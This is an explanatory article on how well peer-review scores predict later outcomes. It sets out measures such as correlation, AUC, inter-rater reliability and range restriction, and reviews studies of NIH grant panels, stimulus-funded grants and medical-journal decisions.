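# How well expert judgments of plans and finished work predict later outcomes

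## What predictive validity means and how it is measured

A review panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that pays for much of American medical research, scores a proposal years before anyone knows what the research will find. Three assigned reviewers read the proposal and give preliminary scores. If their average is in roughly the better half, the whole committee discusses the proposal and each eligible member scores it. The NIH then converts the committee's average into a percentile, as Lindner and Nakamura (2015) describe in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. A proposal at the 12th percentile will probably get funding, since only 12% of the applications before that panel scored as well or better. The project will then run for up to five years.

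A single project's success or failure is weak evidence of whether its score was right, because good proposals can fail for unforeseeable reasons and mediocre ones can get lucky. A test needs to compare many proposals to see whether those with better scores generally turn out better than those with worse scores, and by how much.

The question of predictive validity comes up wherever experts judge something before its results are known. Journal referees assess papers that nobody has cited yet. Judges at business-plan competitions rank companies that may not have any customers, and people now score the plans and reasoning of AI systems before anyone has tried the plans. Most of the terms used to study predictive validity come from psychologists who study entrance exams and hiring tests.

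### The terms

*Predictive validity* is how well judgments predict outcomes that are not yet known. Researchers usually report it as the correlation, r, between the judges' scores and the outcomes. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means that outcomes rise with scores in a perfect straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with the scores, which is 9% when r is 0.3.

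The *outcome measure* is the later result that the researcher counts as success. For the NIH proposal, it could be the citations to its papers, the patents that follow, or whether another laboratory gets the same result. Predictive validity is always specific to a judgment and an outcome measure, so the same panel could predict citations fairly well but be unable to predict replication.

*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which independent judges give the same item the same score. If two reviewers score the same fifty proposals independently and their scores correlate at 0.3, the reliability of one reviewer's score is about 0.3. Studies often report reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from who reviewed them. Reliable scores may still fail to predict outcomes. For example, two reviewers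 who both reward long bibliographies will give similar scores, even if bibliography length is unrelated to a project's later success.

*Incremental validity* is how much a judgment adds to what simple known facts already predict. Suppose panel scores correlate at 0.3 with later citations, and a count of the applicant's past papers correlates at 0.4 with those citations and at 0.6 with the scores, because reviewers look at the record too. The paper count alone then accounts for 16% of the variation in citations, and the count and scores together account for 16.6%. The scores are a fair predictor on their own but add almost nothing to the paper count.

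Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a company survives. For these, researchers often use the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, judges might score five start-ups, giving 6, 5 and 3 points to the three that later survive and 4 and 2 to the two that close. The survivor had the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a survivor and a closure, so the AUC is about 0.83.

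When the judgment is a probability, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, 0.18. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline but an easy one to beat when successes are rare. If one project in ten succeeds, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular project.

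A forecaster can have a high AUC and a poor Brier score, because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, while the Brier score also depends on their values. For example, a forecaster who says 60% for every event that happens and 55% for every event that doesn't has a perfect AUC of 1. If half the events happen, the same forecaster's Brier score is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

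### From a correlation to a choice between two items

An r of 0.4 is hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, translated it into something easier. Pick two items at random. How likely is it that the one with the higher score also turns out better? If scores and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution (two bell curves with a straight-line relation between them), the chance is

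1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. That comes to 56% at r = 0.2, 63% at r = 0.4 and 70% at r = 0.6. Even at r = 0.9, which no panel of human judges should expect to reach, about one pair in seven comes out the wrong way round.

The formula follows from the difference between the two items' scores and the difference between their outcomes, subtracted in the same order. Both differences have a mean of zero, and they have the same correlation, r, as the scores and outcomes themselves. The higher-rated item turns out better exactly when the two differences have the same sign. The differences can be treated as measurements of one random point along two directions in a plane, where the angle between the directions has cosine r. The probability that the measurements have opposite signs is that angle divided by π, so the probability that they have the same sign is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which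 equals the formula above.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that someone above average on one measure is also above average on the other. Li and Tze (2021), in *Analytic and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Common-Language Effect Size Estimate*, repeat Dunlap's example of the heights of fathers and sons. At a correlation of 0.4, a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. They stress that the conversion holds only under the normal distribution. Citation counts are far from normally distributed because a few papers receive most of the citations. For citation counts, the percentages are therefore only a guide, and counting the pairs directly is safer.

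These percentages also average over all pairs, whether their scores are close together or far apart. At r = 0.4, the higher-scored item turns out better about 73% of the time when the scores are two standard deviations apart, and 52% of the time when they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. A funder choosing between the last proposal above the line and the first one below it is nearly always comparing scores that are close together.

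### Noise in the scores and in the outcomes

Suppose that a very large crowd of reviewers, averaged together, would predict the true quality of a project's results quite well. A study will find a lower correlation than that, because it has the scores of a few reviewers and not of a crowd, and because its outcome measure has random error of its own. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, write each source of random error as a multiplier on the correlation, equal to the square root of the reliability. Put together:

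observed r = true r × √(score reliability × outcome reliability)

Here "true r" means the correlation that would appear if scores and outcomes were both free of error. Suppose the true r is 0.6, a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.7. The product of the reliabilities is 0.21, and its square root is 0.46. Multiplying the true r by that square root gives an observed r of about 0.27. With these reliabilities, a study could not be expected to find an r above 0.46 even if the true r were 1.

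In grant review, the reliability of a single rater may be lower than 0.3. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated the reliability of one review at four Norwegian funders to be between 0.18 and 0.29. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that the correlation between two reviewers at American and European funders is commonly 0.2 to 0.4, and adds that correlations this low limit how well any other measure can agree with the reviewers.

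Averaging helps, because the part of the score that reflects the proposal is the same for every rater, while the raters' individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If five raters each have a reliability of 0.3, their average has a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. Replacing 0.3 with 0.68 in the earlier calculation raises the observed r from 0.27 to about 0.41.

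| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Observed r (true r 0.6, outcome reliability 0.7) | Chance that the higher-rated of two items turns out better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 65% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |

Most of the gain from adding raters comes from the first few. After that, the main obstacle is noise in the outcome measure, which more raters don't reduce. A common threshold for "good" reliability is 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that their four funders would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application to reach it. In practice, the funders averaged about 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65.

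Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting for each reviewer's general severity or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Nearly all of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make their errors independently. A panel that talks before it scores breaks this assumption. Its members' scores will move closer together, but this may happen because a senior member spoke first, in which case the higher agreement adds no information. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. If every reviewer overrates fashionable topics, the average of a hundred reviewers' scores will be very reliable but still too high for those topics.

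When ratings are unreliable, stronger applicants can lose out to weaker ones. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) illustrates this by estimating selection errors from published reliabilities. In its worst case, with two raters, a single-rater reliability of 0.14 and funding for 5% of applicants, the estimated false positive rate was 0.75, meaning that three in four funded applicants would not belong in the true top 5%.

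### Range restriction

Studies of grant panels usually have outcomes only for funded projects, which are the ones that scored well. Lindner and Nakamura found that 97% of funded NIH applications from 2007 and 2008 had scores at the 30th percentile or better. When outcomes are known only for items that scored well, the correlation between scores and outcomes is lower, an effect called *range restriction*. This happens because the remaining scores lie close together, while luck affects the outcomes as much as before.

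A textbook chapter, *Direct Selection*, uses two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, to show how restricting the range of scores lowers a correlation. The two tests correlated at 0.66 across the full sample, but the same tests correlated at 0.43 among students who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

How far the correlation falls depends on u, the standard deviation of the scores among the selected items divided by the standard deviation among all items. When selection goes strictly by the score, Hunter and colleagues give the relation as

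restricted r = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

For the top 20% of a normal distribution, u is about 0.47, so a full-range r of 0.4 falls to 0.187/0.935, or about 0.20. The share of pairs judged correctly falls from 63% to about 56%. Dropping only the bottom half of the items already lowers r from 0.4 to 0.25.

Range restriction lowers the observed correlation further, on top of the effect of noisy scoring. The single rater above had an observed r of 0.27, although the true r was 0.6. If a study follows only the 20% that this rater scored highest, it can expect to find a correlation of about 0.13. Many readers would take that as proof that the reviewers could not predict outcomes.

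A researcher can reverse the formula to estimate the full-range correlation from the restricted one. This works if the relation between scores and outcomes is equally steep, and the scatter around it equally wide, across the whole range. For a grant panel, this has to be assumed for projects that nobody carried out. The method also requires that applicants were selected on the score alone. At the NIH, about 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on their scores alone, because staff at the funding institutes saw merit in them. These applications were probably better than most others with similar scores. Selection that also uses other information needs a different correction. Hunter and colleagues estimated that earlier research on hiring had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25% because it used the simple formula where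 it did not apply.

Real data can also differ a lot from what the formula gives. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test for trainee pilots that correlated at 0.64 with finishing flight school, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores. The formula gives about 0.34 for that group. Part of the difference may arise because the formula assumes an outcome that varies by degrees, and this one was pass or fail.

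Whether to correct for range restriction depends on the question. The full-range figure is the right one for judging whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, and the restricted figure is misleadingly low for that purpose. A funder deciding whether to draw lots among the best 20% of proposals should use the restricted figure, uncorrected, because the lottery would choose among only those proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* emphasizes this range because the NIH's funding line usually falls inside it, and cites an AUC of 0.54 for grants that scored in the best fifth.

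Reliability also shrinks when applications fall within a narrow range. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers disagreed least in absolute terms, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, had the lowest reliability of the four, 0.18. Its applications received fairly similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. A near-zero reliability from a study of only top applications is therefore weak evidence about the reviewers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven earlier studies with reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50, and notes that several included only some of the applications, such as the top 18%.

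### Poor proxies and judgments that change the outcome

Random error in an outcome measure averages out over enough cases. A measure that captures the wrong thing does not improve with more data. Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations are a measure of this second sort. Authors cite the papers that help them persuade their readers, so studies with striking, statistically significant results collect more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null results, and some papers with over a thousand citations have turned out not to replicate. (Both authors worked at the NIH office that manages peer review, and so had some interest in the conclusion that citations can't show its panels to be poor predictors. The complaint about citations is a common one all the same.)

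A poor proxy for research value can make a panel look better or worse at predicting that value than it is. Suppose panel scores correlate at 0.4 with the real value of the research, and citations correlate with that value at 0.5. If value is the only link between scores and citations, the two will correlate at only 0.2, and the panel will look worse than it is. But they may well be linked in another way, for example if reviewers and the scientists who decide what to cite both favour well-known laboratories. Scores and citations could then correlate even if neither had much to do with value, and the panel would look better than it is. Researchers can partly check for this by measuring incremental validity, which here means testing whether the scores still predict citations among applicants with similar records.

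The other difficulty is that the judgment may itself help to bring about the outcome. A funded project can succeed because its grant pays for salaries and equipment that a rejected team lacks. If a study finds that funded teams published more than rejected ones, the difference could reflect the merit the panel saw in the proposals, the effect of the money, or both, and the comparison alone cannot separate them.

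Researchers often respond by comparing funded projects only with one another. This removes the largest part of the problem, but it introduces range restriction and leaves some of the problem in place. At the NIH, for example, institutes reduced the budgets and shortened the terms of funded projects, and made larger cuts when scores were worse. Even among funded projects, a better score therefore meant an award closer to what the applicant had requested. Prestige can affect results in the same way as money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it, as another possible explanation for why NIH scores seemed to predict results in the top 2%, the only part of the range where they did.

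A review can also improve a project and thereby make its own low score look wrong. For example, a reviewer marks a proposal down for a design flaw, the applicant fixes the flaw before the work begins, and the project goes well. The criticism was correct and useful, but the data show a prediction error because the score was for the original plan and the outcome came from the revised one.

The cleanest remedy is to keep the score from affecting what happens next. For grants, Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would have to fund projects at random from the whole range of applications, which would mean paying for research that reviewers thought poor. They say no one had run such a test at the NIH when they wrote. If the work will go ahead regardless of anyone's opinion, researchers can get much the same protection at almost no cost by recording the judgments beforehand and keeping them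 from the people who do the work.

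## Grant panel scores and what funded research later produced

Much of the evidence on grant panels comes from the NIH. The agency keeps a score for every application its panels discuss, and it requires grant holders to cite the grant number in the resulting papers. Researchers can therefore match a funded project's score with its papers and count how often other scientists cited them.

### How the NIH gets from scores to awards

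The NIH's review panels, called study sections, consist mostly of scientists from outside the federal government. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* describes how they worked in the mid-2010s. Reviewers considered five criteria: the significance of the question, the investigators, the innovation, the approach and the research environment. If the panel discussed an application, each eligible member then gave it one overall score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The NIH averaged these scores and multiplied the result by ten, so final scores could range from 10 (best) to 90 (worst).

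Some panels score more generously than others. The NIH removes these differences by converting each application's average score into a percentile rank among applications from the same study section. This also removes any real differences in overall quality between panels' applications, so half the proposals in an excellent group still rank below that panel's median.

NIH funding decisions depend largely, but not entirely, on an application's percentile. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, has its own budget and an advisory council that considers how well an application fits the institute's programmes. Institutes generally fund applications in order of percentile up to a cutoff called the payline, then make exceptions. In the 2007 and 2008 data that Lindner and Nakamura analysed, institutes funded 95–96% of applications in the best ten percentiles, 86% of those between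 the 10th and 15th, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. The share of awards made out of order ranged from 3% at the National Institute on Aging to more than 30% at some of the smallest institutes.

### Two analyses of the same grants

The largest test of these scores is Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which Science in the Classroom reprints with explanatory notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* They studied 137,215 R01 grants (the NIH's standard grant for a single research project) funded from 1980 to 2008. A little over half funded new projects, and the rest were renewals. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers through 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They left out rejected applications so that the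 effect of receiving money wouldn't influence the comparison.

The average percentile score in Li and Agha's sample was 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. They estimated how much average output fell when the score was one standard deviation worse, then added controls to see whether the panel was just rewarding strong CVs.

| What Li and Agha held constant | Fall in publications | Fall in citations |
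|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Study section, year and institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication history | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The second row compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, which accounts for older grants having had longer to collect citations and for some fields citing more than others. The publication history in the third row includes only citations that the applicant's papers had received by the time of the review, because reviewers could not have known about later ones. About three-quarters of the association between scores and citations remained after all the controls. On this evidence, the scores help predict citations beyond what the controls predict alone.

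The scores best predicted unusual successes. With the full set of controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year, 16.0% fewer in the top 5%, and 14% fewer patents. The relation was steepest among the best scores. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, a difference equal to the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004.

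After accounting for the applicant's background, Li and Agha found no sign that grants with better scores produced fewer rarely cited papers. This counts against the inference in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that panels can identify the very best and the underperformers and struggle only with those in between. Panels may well reject proposals that would have failed badly, but Li and Agha's data cover only funded grants, so they can't show whether panels do.

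Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, about three-quarters of the original sample. NIH paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile by then, and at some institutes they had been around the 10th, so a panel's ability to tell the 5th percentile from the 45th was of little practical use. They tested how well the score separated productive grants from unproductive ones within this narrower range.

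It hardly did. When they split the grants at the median number of citations, the AUC was 0.54. The percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues also calculated that if the NIH could fund only half of these grants and went by the score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of getting the money. (With a correlation this low, the expected figure is closer to 53%. The rounding of percentiles to whole numbers may explain the gap.)

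### How both results can hold

Li and Agha measured how steeply average output falls as scores get worse, while Fang and colleagues measured how much the output of individual grants varies around that average. The average can fall steeply even when output varies enormously from grant to grant.

Fang and colleagues report that each additional percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a gap of ten points went with 96 fewer. That is about a third of 291, the mean number of citations per grant in Li and Agha's full sample, and a difference that any funder would care about. But percentiles within the top 20 have a standard deviation of only about 5.6 points, which corresponds to about 54 citations, while the citations of grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, which implies an AUC of 0.54 under a normal distribution.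 The low AUC and the low share of variation explained therefore both reflect the same weak correlation.

The same rough arithmetic on Li and Agha's numbers gives a correlation of about 0.10 for their whole sample, so their result was not evidence that scores strongly predict how individual grants turn out. The result was highly significant because they had so many grants, and 15% sounds large because it describes an average.

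In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, Clancy offers another explanation for the two teams' disagreement. He suspects it arose because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts instead of logarithms. Citations are very unevenly distributed, with a few grants collecting thousands, and logarithms might well raise the correlation a little by reducing the weight of these extreme cases. They can't change the AUC, though, because it uses citations only to sort grants into those above and below the median, and taking logarithms doesn't move a grant from one group to the other. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's approach but likewise concludes that the scores are not very informative. He notes that a top-scoring proposal is about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper, whereas with an accurate panel it might have been something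 like ten times as likely.

In Li and Agha's smoothed curves, expected citations fall as scores worsen up to about the 50th percentile, though more slowly after the first few points. Fang and colleagues read too much into one of their results, which was that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, and that this was not true from the 3rd percentile on. Later papers, including *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, take this to mean that there is essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. But a gradual slope would fail this test at nearly every step, because the test requires a grant at the 7th percentile to differ reliably from one at the 8th.

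Fang and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its programme priorities. Two of them had already proposed a modified lottery, and *Research Funding* (2016) repeats the case for one. The slope gives a rough idea of how many citations a lottery would lose. If the NIH can fund half of these applications, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half improves the average percentile by about 5 points, which corresponds to 48 more citations per grant, or 16% of the mean. Li and Agha's estimate with full controls gives about 8%. An agency that makes thousands of awards might not want to give up that gain, although a single applicant near the cutoff would hardly notice the difference between the panel and a lottery.

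### Studies at single institutes

Several institutes had studied their own grants and mostly found no correlation between percentile and productivity. Fang and colleagues cite two analyses that found none, one of over 400 renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences and another of 1,492 grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

In *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity*, Doyle, Quinn and colleagues (2015) followed 1,755 new R01 grants that the National Institute of Mental Health funded for at least two years between 2000 and 2009. They found no association between a grant's percentile ranking and its productivity or citation impact after accounting for subject, publication year, the length and size of the grant, and several characteristics of the investigator. But the investigator's earlier funding and productivity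 were moderately strong predictors of citation impact.

Sample size explains some of these null results. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study of 400 grants will find a statistically significant result less than half the time. The study of 1,755 mental health grants would have found one about 96% of the time, so the correlation in those grants was probably lower than 0.09. This may be because they were all new projects, whereas over 40% of Li and Agha's grants were renewals, and reviewers of renewals could see what the previous grant had produced.

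In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), Lauer, Danthi and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by analysing 6,873 new cardiovascular grants that the NHLBI funded between 1980 and 2011. Of the 62,468 resulting articles, 22% were among the most-cited tenth for their topic, type and year, more than twice the average share. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more of these highly cited articles, but percentiles predicted them barely better than chance (AUC 0.52). Grants with better percentiles also had larger budgets, and the association disappeared when Lauer and colleagues counted highly cited articles per million dollars.

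Li and Agha's main analysis does not control for grant size, so some of what they credit to the reviewers' insight may be the effect of larger budgets, though it is hard to say how much. Dividing output by cost makes sense for deciding how an institute should spend a fixed sum. But it is a harsh test of whether reviewers recognise better projects, because the second million dollars usually buys fewer papers than the first, so a large project can look worse per dollar than a small one of equal merit.

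Investigators' records predicted outcomes better than panel scores did, but the comparison favors the records in two ways. Because the NIH selects grants mainly on the percentile, range restriction weakens the percentile's correlation with outcomes more than the record's. Past citations also have an advantage in predicting future ones, since a well-known laboratory may attract citations regardless of the new project's merit. Even so, the panels had those records and were supposed to consider the investigators. If they had used that information well, their scores would probably have shown at least a weak association with impact, but Doyle and colleagues found none.

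### Whether these correlations are valid tests

Lindner and Nakamura argue that a correlation between percentiles and the citations of funded grants is not a valid test of peer review, whatever its size. Nakamura was familiar with these data. Li and Agha thank him for his help, and he and Li supplied the records that Fang and colleagues re-analysed.

The argument also rests on what institutes do after the panel meets, in addition to range restriction and the weakness of citations as a measure. Staff pick out the few poorly scored projects, or parts of projects, that seem better than their scores and negotiate improvements with the applicants, but the scores stay the same. Projects with worse scores also waited longer between review and award, and their budgets and terms were cut more. Lindner and Nakamura take both as signs of how much negotiation went on.

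About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentile scores worse than 50, and the staff must have funded nearly all of these as exceptions. Within this group, worse scores went with more citations, the reverse of the usual relation, which suggests that the staff choose exceptions well. The staff had passed over almost all the other applications in this range, so the result doesn't show that the panels were wrong about such applications in general.

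Staff often make exceptions to the score order near and below the payline, but they have little room to do so among the best scores. In 2007 and 2008 the institutes funded nearly every application in the best ten percentiles, so selection by staff can't explain why so many grants with a percentile of zero attracted no citations. Negotiation could make the panel look less skilled than it was by improving the weaker projects, but smaller budgets and later starts would make it look more skilled by holding those projects back. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

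Range restriction is a stronger point. The correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found among funded grants corresponds to about 0.19 across all applications if those grants are treated as the top fifth of a normal distribution. That is still low, and the estimate relies on an untested assumption about how the rejected projects would have turned out.

Anyone who dismisses the AUC of 0.54 because citations do not measure scientific value would also have to dismiss Li and Agha's 15%, which relies on citations too. There would then be no demonstration that NIH peer review works, which is roughly what Lindner and Nakamura say: its predictive validity "has not yet been demonstrated empirically". They are right that studies of funded grants cannot show how well panels judge the full range of applications. But the studies do show that, among proposals good enough to fund, scores predict later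 citations very weakly.

### Grants that would normally have missed out

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a 2009 US stimulus law, gave researchers something closer to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted. It provided the NIH with $10.4 billion to spend within two years, and the agency used part of it to fund applications that had scored well but fallen beyond the payline. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) reports 3,869 such awards in 2009 and 628 in 2010. The NIH would not otherwise have funded these projects, so their results give some idea of what panels normally turn away.

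Park and colleagues compared the stimulus projects with regular ones, adjusting for award size. The stimulus projects' publications had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar, and most of that gap came from R01s. The regular projects were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper in the top 5% by citations. The stimulus projects were no more likely to produce nothing, which is consistent with Li and Agha's finding that scores don't help identify failures among funded grants.

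The differences almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for a few observable facts, including the team's size, its recent grant money and its institution's history of NIH awards. They suggest that the NIH uses such facts as cues to quality. That would make the selection sensible, but it also means that someone who knew those facts could have predicted most of the difference without reading the proposals. This result is closer to Doyle and colleagues' than to Li and Agha's.

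Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 458 grants that in 2009 met the heart institute's payline, the score cutoff for funding, with 165 that it could fund only because of the stimulus. The median citation impact per million dollars was 2.03 for the payline grants and 2.15 for the stimulus grants, a difference well within chance. But the stimulus grants were much smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, and ran for three years instead of nearly five. They produced about 6.0 papers each, against 8.5 for the payline grants. If money has diminishing returns, the comparison per dollar favored the smaller grants, so the stimulus projects could have been somewhat weaker despite the similar results.

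Both studies reduce the range restriction but don't remove it. The stimulus projects had still received good scores, and the NIH chose which of them to fund. As Clancy points out, Park and colleagues also lacked the data to compare projects just above the payline with projects just below it. They compared all the projects above the payline with a group below it. The projects above included the top-scoring proposals, where Li and Agha found the scores most informative, so the gap at the payline is probably smaller than 13.8%. Neither study covers the half of applications that panels set aside without discussion, and nobody can observe what an unfunded proposal would have produced with funding.

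### How far reviewers of the same application agree

A panel's score can predict results only to the extent that it depends on the proposal rather than on who reviewed it. To test this, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement in the scores or the written critiques. Two reviewers' scores differed about as much when they rated the same proposal as when they rated different ones.

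The NIH had eventually funded all 25 of those projects, so Pier and colleagues had reviewers rank proposals that were all fairly good. Reliability tends to fall when proposals differ so little in quality, so the result is poor evidence that reviewers can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. It is better evidence of how reliably they can choose among applications near the NIH's payline, which are also fairly good and similar in quality.

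Reviewers agree more, though still not much, in studies with a wider range of applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations for averaged ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and of 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. Random error in the averaged score shrinks its correlation with later outcomes by about 30% if the score's reliability is 0.5, and by close to 60% if it is 0.18. Disagreement that large could not by itself reduce a strong correlation to 0.09, but among proposals as similar as the ones Pier and colleagues used, disagreement could account for nearly all of the correlation's weakness.

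*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) measured how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better than pairs with less. The difference is partly due to where the threshold lies. Two reviewers can be a full point apart on a poor application and still both reject it, while a smaller gap can split them over a good one. The raw scores actually differed more for the poorer applications. But funders have to set a threshold, and reviewers who both favour a proposal often disagree about whether it should be funded.

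It is unclear what would reduce disagreement among reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether reviewers agreed more when they had more experience or expertise, were more alike, or reviewed in greater depth. Several of these factors had statistically significant effects, but most were small.

### Other funders and recent trials

Outside the NIH, studies that link scores to results are fewer and smaller. One programme whose applications the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed funded 227 of 2,063 proposals between 1999 and 2006, based on the average score from a median of ten reviewers per proposal. An earlier study had linked those averages to later citations. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines whether disagreement among reviewers adds information about later citations,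 on the theory that a proposal some reviewers love and others dislike may be a risky idea with large potential benefits. If it does, funders who look only at the average miss that information. Because the programme funded only 11% of its applications, its data have the same range restriction as the NIH's.

A broader review by Guthrie and colleagues, quoted in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, found peer review to be "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". This matches the NIH results fairly well, though nearly all such research covers only funded proposals.

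Some funders are now changing who reviews proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* (2026) describes a trial in which applicants to a funding call reviewed one another's proposals while a conventional panel considered the same call. The applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of all 140 proposals, about ten for each. The panellists wrote two for each of the 70 proposals on a shortlist. The average scores were almost the same, 5.81 from the applicants and 5.91 from the panel. But the averages cover different sets of proposals, and similar averages don't show that the two groups preferred the same ones.

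The applicants' reviews took 1,763 hours, compared with 279 for the panel's shortlisting, reviewing and meeting. Ten independent reviews should give a more reliable score than two, and the applicants scored all the proposals, including those the panel didn't shortlist. The funder could find out whether the extra hours led to better predictions by tracking the projects' outcomes.

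## Journal and conference reviews and later citations

Researchers can check a journal's judgment of most of its submissions, including ones it rejected, by counting later citations. Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*, a chemistry journal, rejected 1,021 of the manuscripts it reviewed in 2000, and *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* traced 959 of them (94%) to 136 other journals. By contrast, a project that a funder turns down often doesn't happen, so nobody learns how it would have gone.

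Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones is still an imperfect test of reviewers' judgment, because the journal's decision can itself affect citations. A rejected paper comes out later, often in a less prominent journal, and sometimes after its authors have used the reviews to improve it. An accepted paper may gain citations simply because it appeared in *The Lancet*. Comparisons among rejected papers avoid much of this problem. If a journal rejected two papers and the one with the better reviews later received more citations, publication in that journal can't explain the difference.

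### Three medical journals and the papers they missed

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts that authors submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted only 62. Another 757 came out elsewhere, and the remaining 189 either changed beyond recognition or disappeared. (Those figures make 819 published papers, while Siler and colleagues give a total of 808. The difference is too small to matter here.)

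Editors at these journals desk-reject most submissions, meaning they reject them without sending them to referees. Desk-rejected papers later received fewer citations on average than papers rejected after review. Clancy reports a positive but weak correlation between referees' scores and later citations among 89 papers that the journals reviewed and rejected. The correlation was also positive among the accepted papers, but there were so few of them that it could easily have been chance.

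The journals did much worse with the most successful papers. They rejected the 14 most-cited papers in the sample, 12 of them without review. Siler and colleagues suggest that journals have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work.

These results are consistent. The journals accepted about 8% of the papers that were eventually published. If they had picked that 8% at random, they would have accepted one of the 14 most cited papers on average, and none of them about a third of the time. If their judgments had instead correlated at 0.2 with later citations, and both followed a normal distribution, a paper in the top 2% by citations would have had about a 17% chance of acceptance. That is twice the chance under random selection, but the journals would still have rejected five out of six such papers. They would have accepted two or three of the 14 on average, and none about 7% of the time.

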